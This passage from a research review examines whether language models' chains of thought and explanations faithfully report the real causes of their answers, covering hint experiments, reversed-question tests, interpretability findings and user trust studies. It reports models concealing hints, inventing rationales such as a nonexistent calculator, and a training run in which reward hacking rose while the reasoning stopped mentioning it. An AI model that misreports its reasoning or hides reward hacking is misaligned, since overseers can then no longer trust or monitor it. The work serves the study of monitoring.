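Young repeated the design with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. It was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%), although Young had expected it to be lowest for hints hidden in data or in grading code.

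These percentages depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to an opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. For example, a model might write "the professor suggests A, but let me check", work through the problem and choose A. One judge could count this as disclosure, while another might not, because the model never admitted following the professor.

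Chatbot users often see only the final answer, which may omit what the chain of thought includes. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither, so the visible answer contained these words only about a third of the time. But the study searched for keywords, and a word like "professor" can appear without any admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

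*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant in which the researchers plant the cause in the model's own chain of thought. If Einstein is an expected answer to a question, they might insert a decision not to mention him because pseudo-scientists have adopted his name. They then check whether the model leaves Einstein out and whether it reports the planted reason. As the title indicates, the planted text affects the answers but the models don't disclose it. This is close to the split-brain experiment because the researchers know what caused the omission and can compare it with the reason the model gives.

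All the hint experiments face the objection that a model can leave out a cause without giving a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account, and that leaving out a hint doesn't make the account unfaithful. The objection is reasonable if the hint was one influence among several. It is less convincing when the answer changes only because of the hint and the model presents a complete argument without mentioning it, because a reader would naturally take that argument to be the reason for the answer.

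### The same answer to opposite questions

Ordinary users seldom include misleading hints in their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without such hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", on topics such as film lengths, release dates and the locations of cities. Exactly one question in each pair should get a "yes". They asked a model each question separately, at least ten times, to tell a pattern from an occasional slip.

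In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, so the river can't be further south, and correctly answered no. It gave this answer 198 times out of 200.

The second question was whether the salt flat is south of the river. By the same reasoning, the answer is yes. But the model again answered no, this time with the explanation that the two places are on different continents and so far apart that "south of" has no practical meaning. It did so 126 times out of 200. Each argument looks coherent on its own, but using both is inconsistent.

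Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. In this pair it was 99% for the first and at most 37% for the second. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least five percentage points across the group of similar questions. Finally, this leaning had to favour the wrong answer on the question the model did worse on. Together, the conditions suggest that a preference for "no" affected the answer and that the model then found an argument for it. The table shows the results for some of the models.

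| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Rates in earlier versions of the data were between 3.2% and 19.6%, and stricter filtering lowered them considerably. One of the researchers checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand and judged about 2% ambiguous, so a rate of 0.37% could come partly from unclear questions. The high rates are more reliable. GPT-4o mini's rate was about 13% at every level of randomness tested.

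A rate also doesn't measure how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful in general. The criteria can only identify pairs in which one question usually gets a wrong answer. If a model leans towards answering no and the right answer is no, the same influence may be present but go undetected.

Letting a model reason for longer sometimes led it to invent more reasons. With the smaller reasoning allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to choose, at least some of the time, on 27.1% of questions because it lacked information. With the larger allowance, this fell to 6.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues read the replies and found that the model sometimes made up reasons for a yes or no where it had previously declined to answer. But they found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and unfaithfulness (a correlation of 0.009), so the longer unfaithful chains in the hint experiments don't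 show that unfaithful reasoning is longer in general.

Reversing the question may lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. In that case, the reasoning could be mistaken but faithful. This may explain some of the pairs, because in a median of 52% of a model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed facts, such as a film's release date, without changing its line of argument. But faulty recall doesn't explain the median of 18% in which the model used the same facts for both questions and argued differently, as Gemini did with the river and the salt flat. Measurements inside the models provide some further evidence that the leaning comes before the reasoning.

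### Right answers with unfaithful reasons

Gemini's argument about hemispheres is sound, and its answer to the first question is right. But if the model was going to answer no anyway, the argument may have had little effect on the answer. Fact-checking the reply would find no errors, and only the reversed question gives a reason for doubt.

Hints can have the same effect. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) describes tests with some hints that point to the correct answer and some that don't. When a model uses a correct hint without mentioning it, the answer is right, but the reasoning still omits where it came from. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with harmful or helpful hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. In that experiment, failure to mention a hint would have been evidence that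 the hint was helpful, the opposite of what a sign of error should indicate.

A rationale can also be bad in a way that a reader could see, while the answer is still correct. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. They also used the 2024 exam, which was too recent to be in the models' training data. One of its problems asks for which positive whole numbers *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

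2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2 it tried *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, which doesn't work because the left side is 14 and the right side is 16. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. There are indeed none, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that, and the reply contained no careful examination. In a separate conversation, the model judged the step invalid.

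Arcuschin and colleagues call these steps unfaithful illogical shortcuts. The shortcuts were less common in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same three developers. The researchers kept only replies whose final answer was right, so rejecting every answer with such a step would mean rejecting correct answers. Any method of detecting errors by checking rationales has this problem, because an invalid argument removes a reason to believe the answer but doesn't show that the answer is false.

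### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Google has evidence that trying to make models more honest by penalising chains of thought that discuss cheating can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) explains that the run was small and not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

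During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These figures measure different things. Suppose the 26% rise is real, and the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it left unmentioned would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, though apparently in fewer words. Someone who saw only the drop in vocabulary would think hacking had become much rarer, when it had probably become more common.

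Google also examined a comparable run after it had stopped showing the reasoning to the grader. In that run, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is a single small run, but it shows how a chain of thought can become less faithful without anyone intending it. Training can also make a chain of thought more faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method by Turpin and others that teaches models to mention such influences and that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

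### When a model needs its reasoning

A hint such as "the answer is A" takes no work to understand, so a model doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that people should expect a chain of thought to be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests this with hints of varying difficulty. One hint was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add four to the solution.

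METR used mathematics questions with whole-number answers instead of multiple choice, to prevent lucky guesses, and chose ones that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts. A model that answered such a question correctly after receiving a hint had almost certainly used the hint. To measure a hint's difficulty, METR asked the models to work it out without written reasoning. If they gave the correct solution a probability of 1% or less, METR concluded that they needed a chain of thought to use the hint. By this test, the three older types of hint that METR repeated were all trivial.

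Among 21,272 runs with hints that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the hint nor mentioned using one. But METR acknowledges that its standard is looser than the one in earlier experiments. METR counts a chain of thought as faithful if it includes every major step from the hint to the answer, even if it gives a false account of where the hint came from. In METR's example, a model receives the hint "7 + 8 * 2", claims that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This counts as faithful because the model shows the calculation, even though it made up the dream. When METR required models to acknowledge the hint itself, they often didn't, even with difficult hints.

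The looser standard suits METR's purpose of detecting misconduct. METR gave another model, o3, the question and the chain of thought but not the hint, and asked it whether the first model had solved the problem or used a hint. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with hints and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did nearly as well on trivial hints, even though models often didn't acknowledge them. But if only one run in 100 used a hint, about four out of five flags would be false alarms. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints reliably, and this prompt may have made the models more likely to write about the hints.

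Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) challenge METR's argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models difficult tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details and laboratory results. They then removed one detail at a time and sampled the model's answers again, at least 1,000 times in their main design. If *p*₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the detail and *p*₀ the chance without it, then at least

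*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers depended on the detail. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, *R* is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. As in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent experiment, the calculation doesn't identify which particular answers the cause affected. Bürger and colleagues therefore compare *R* with the share of chains of thought that give the detail as a reason. If that share is lower than *R*, some of the reasoning must leave out a real influence.

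The researchers included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning is unlikely to have been a justification for a diagnosis it had already reached. In their main results, from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

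Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seems to pass through the model's reasoning, even though it isn't acknowledged there. The researchers tested whether the model instead used its reasoning to interpret the laboratory results and added the effect of these details only at the end. They took chains of thought written without the detail being tested and found the point at which the model settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged, and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry.

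These findings and METR's are compatible. A model that has to solve a puzzle to use a hint needs to write down the steps, but a patient's sex can make one diagnosis seem slightly more likely at many points without the model ever needing to mention it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the influence. They tested models of at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, and their measure assumes that a model ought to mention any influence large enough to detect. All the diagnoses in the calculation are correct, and sex may well be a legitimate consideration in making them, so its absence from the stated reasons isn't evidence of a mistake.

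METR's argument also covers fewer tasks as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do many more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could. OpenAI also described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but describes its reasoning as still legible and informative.

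## Measurements inside the model while it explains

If models do more of their work without writing it down, researchers have to look for the causes of an answer in the model's internal computation. Hint experiments can show that a hint changed an answer, but not how the model got from the hint to the answer. Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity as it writes, so they can compare its stated explanation with at least part of the computation that produced the answer.

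### Features, attribution graphs and probes

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each plays a part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activity (particular combinations of these numbers) that stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate the activations *x* as

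*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *a* is how active that feature is at the current token, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps almost all the *a*s at zero, so only a few features describe each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

An attribution graph maps which features drive an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, starts with a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for part of the original network. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features raised or lowered the activity of others, with weak links removed. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas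 is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are the successes. The replacement model is also imperfect, and it leaves out how the model selects the earlier tokens it draws information from. The graphs can therefore show that a model sometimes works in a certain way, but not how often.

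A simpler method is to train a probe. Researchers collect activations from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier (usually a weighted sum of the activations) to predict the label. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information correlated with correctness. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something else correlated with correctness, such as how easy the question is.

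### Adding 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. The graph shows two parallel routes to this answer. One estimates the size of the sum, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "near 92". The other finds only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

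The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. But when they made a graph of the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted its internal connections. Its explanations therefore need not match its method. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

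The explanation is unfaithful, although its arithmetic is sound. It isn't entirely unrelated to the computation, since both combine the 6 and the 9.

There is also evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's predictions. It is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

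### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the addition example, the model gave its explanation after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also examined chains of thought, using some problems that the model could solve and some that it couldn't.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that the model worked out the square root of 64, as its reasoning stated. Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. Its response gave a number and attributed it to a calculator, although the model had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, but the researchers can't rule out one that their tools missed. The model may also have done slightly better than a blind guess by favouring values near 1 or −1, where cosines are most common.

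They then gave the model a problem with the same cosine, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 lead to a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the written reasoning, the 0.8 comes first and leads to 4, but in the computation the 4 comes first. (The true cosine, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 doesn't look absurd.)

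Two tests support this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to give 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model found the right answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

Anyone can change the suggested answer without looking inside the model, as the hint experiments did. The graph also shows how the suggestion produced the false step, but not why the model used the suggestion at all, because that depends on the part of the computation that the method leaves out. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which made the search easier than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

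These graphs show an internal difference between an honest chain of thought and an invented one. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether unfaithful reasoning shares features across many prompts, as an automatic detector would require.

### How a familiar name lets a fabrication through

A third set of examples concerns why the model answers at all when it doesn't know. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Pickleball" when it continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", but when it answers as an assistant, it apologises and says it has no record of this person.

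The graphs suggest that this apology is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model responds to a user, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. With Michael Jordan, the suppression works and the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model apologizes. When the researchers switched those features on, the model named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess.

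The circuit can fail without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without suppression when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who helped run the experiment.

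The circuit seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, when it should respond to whether the model knows the particular fact. This explains how a fabricated answer gets past the default refusal, but not where a rationale for it would come from. The account is also incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' natural activity.

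Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had already found similar features in other models, mainly the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active almost only on known items or on unknown ones, across all four categories. The best "unknown" feature responded to altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the best "known" feature responded to the correct names.

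To test whether these features affect the model's responses, they added a feature's direction *d* to the smaller model's activations while it responded to 100 questions about unknown items. Each activation *x* became *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all the questions. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

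The internal signal had little influence on what the smaller model reported about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an item, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items, and changing the features shifted that tendency only slightly.

### What correctness probes detect

A model's activations can contain evidence that its answer is wrong even when the text gives no hint of it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten sets of questions. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.71 at the end of the reply and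 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. The signal seems easier to detect in the answer than in whatever the model writes after it, including any rationale.

Some of the signal probably reflects the question's difficulty, since a probe already reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. But difficulty can't explain the probe's success at choosing among 30 answers that the researchers sampled for the same question. When the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the probe's choice was right much more often than the model's usual answer. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the categories where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

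A probe trained on trivia might work on other factual questions, but the probes rarely did better than output probabilities on kinds of task they had not been trained on. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had found a similar lack of transfer, and suggested that probes may learn the peculiarities of one task or that no consistent signal of hallucination exists. Later results on standard benchmarks look more encouraging. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found a signal in the middle layers of three small models, and a weighted sum detected it almost as well as more complex probes did. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, notes that reported progress in this field depends heavily on how the benchmarks are built.

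Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes detect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. If a model has never learned where an obscure person was born, it picks a city with little basis. But if it writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association (Obama lived there) to give a wrong answer. To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated with the name if the predictions changed more than was typical for correct answers.

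| Signal, Llama 3 8B | AUROC, errors not associated with the name | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For detecting unassociated errors, the subject's Wikipedia page views (last row) are almost as useful as the model's activations, and they require no access to the model. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from detecting obscure subjects. For associated errors, page views and answer probability are useless and the probes are weak. Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors on the most popular subjects, but only about 1% on the least popular. The Karpathy answer looks like an associated error, since both the name and the paper are linked to deep learning.

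Probes may also follow the model's own opinion of its answer. This is hard to notice, because models usually judge their right answers to be right and their wrong ones to be wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, therefore looked for answers on which judgement and truth disagree. Four models with at most 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, and then judged whether their own answers were correct. Let *A* be the average activations for right answers that the model accepts, *B* for right answers it rejects, *C* for wrong answers it accepts and *D* for wrong answers it rejects. The directions for judgement and for correctness are then

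judgement = [(*A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)] / 2

correctness = [(*A* − *C*) + (*B* − *D*)] / 2

and they add up to *A* − *D*. A probe that compares accepted right answers with rejected wrong ones therefore mixes the two.

Lu took directions from one subject and tested them on the other, using only right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. The judgement direction separated accepted from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44 for separating right from wrong answers, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rank the accepted wrong answers higher. A direction that Lu calculated from correctness labels alone also tended to rank the wrong answers higher.

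These cases are unusual by design. A probe that follows the model's judgement can still do well on ordinary answers, where judgement and truth mostly agree, but it would fail on wrong answers that the model endorses. Lu tested only simple directions based on averages, so other kinds of probe might do better.

### Wrong answers despite knowing the facts

A model can fabricate an answer even when it has the relevant facts, because it can fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question contained a description that fitted both scientists and one fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose between them without searching the web. The researchers also asked it two separate questions to check whether it knew the relevant fact about each scientist.

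| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |

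Knowing the facts did help. With low thinking, Claude chose wrongly on 19% of the questions for which it knew both facts, compared with 40% of the rest. With high thinking, the 19% fell to under 3%, so reasoning seems to help the model use what it knows. Supplying both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated errors for most models. (Gemini's low error rate is hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped to write the questions.)

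Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts. In their theory, a model gives the wrong answer if the association behind it was common enough in the training data to outweigh the association that the prompt calls for. In their example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

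The theorem behind this assumes that, once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative plausibility. This nearly assumes the failure the theorem is meant to explain. The simplest version of the theory also fails, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must link a person to a particular attribute, such as an award. They call their evidence behavioural because they could not see the models' computations or training data.

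They did test detectors on the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the full set of questions, three kinds of probe reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66, including 0.65 for one in Aiersilan's style. Methods based on uncertainty did worse, at 0.53 to 0.58.

### Can models report what happens inside them?

The addition example shows a model misdescribing its own computation, but models may still describe theirs correctly in other cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations in a known way. He recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to its activations while it answered a question about its internal state. The prompt had explained that someone might inject "thoughts" in this way.

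Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. With injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Even a successful report may be partly invented. In the reply about loudness, the model also described the thought as overly intense, but Lindsey could verify only that it had noticed something and named it correctly.

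Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped-photograph experiment. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its internal state, and altering that state made the account false.

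The ability to detect an injection may be more common than ordinary replies suggest. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model was asked whether there had been an injection. Its most likely reply was always "no", but its intermediate layers carried a signal of the injection. Better prompts raised accuracy to as much as 84%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model may notice only that something is odd. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without changing its activations directly. Four open models often reported an injection in this condition, even when instructed to tell the two apart. They couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers with access only to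 the input did as well as the models.

Their standard for introspection requires evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such. This is stricter than faithfulness, which only requires a rationale to report the real cause. Their results still matter for rationales, because a report that something is unusual doesn't identify a cause.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models can predict their own behaviour using information that outsiders lack. Singh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice. The models then reported those weights accurately, much as people did in the study of rental homes. However, they may have been recalling stored knowledge about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it. A model that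 relies on such knowledge could describe its habits correctly and still be wrong about why it gave a particular answer.

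## Experiments on people who read AI explanations

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only its reply. They can't inspect its activations or repeat the question a thousand times, so they may accept or reject the answer based on how its rationale reads. The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience didn't establish whether a rationale also makes people accept something false. Experiments with AI answers can test this.

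### Telling help from persuasion

Let *r* be the share of right AI answers that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong answers they accept. A helpful explanation widens the gap *r* − *w* by helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas a merely persuasive one raises both rates about equally.

A study that reports only how often people end up with the right answer can miss this difference. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time and each question has two possible answers, then

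accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

An explanation that raises both *r* and *w* by 10 percentage points changes people's accuracy by (2*p* − 1) × 10 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 8 points, although they are no better at spotting errors. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that earlier experiments on classifiers, the specialised AI systems studied before chatbots, mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised. Explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone would have done better still. In Bansal and colleagues' own experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations gave no benefit over showing how confident the AI was, and they made people agree with the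 AI more often whether or not it was right.

### Explanations with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of explanations from a language model. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants also saw answers from "Theta", a fictional AI model. Some came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

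For each question, the researchers had ChatGPT write explanations supporting both the right answer and the wrong one. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the evidence is stronger for right answers. Acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and by 4.6 points, or 14 of the 308 participants, for wrong ones. A simple comparison of acceptance rates for wrong answers with and without explanations gives a *p* of about 0.15. Still, Kim and colleagues found no evidence in their statistical model that explanations affect agreement differently when the answer is wrong.

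Participants who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start. Explanations narrowed this gap a little. Participants' overall accuracy was 44.5% with only an answer, 47.7% with an explanation, and highest, at 52.6%, with sources and no explanation.

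Participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.5 out of 7 for both right and wrong answers. Explanations also made them less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which might have revealed the mistakes. After a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question when they had seen no explanation, compared with 28% when they had seen one.

Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when they were given sources, although they clicked on the sources in only about a quarter of cases. The links came from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could find evidence against a wrong answer. Invented or irrelevant sources would not provide that evidence, and they might make wrong answers more convincing, since some participants wrote that links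 alone made an answer more credible.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted these three answers less often than either wrong answers with a consistent explanation or wrong answers with no explanation. However, the contradictions were not planted, and the three questions they occurred in may have differed from the others in other ways.

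*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used much harder questions: mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew the basics, but could rarely solve such problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

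The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation in which a different model argued that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation in which that model argued both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
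|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

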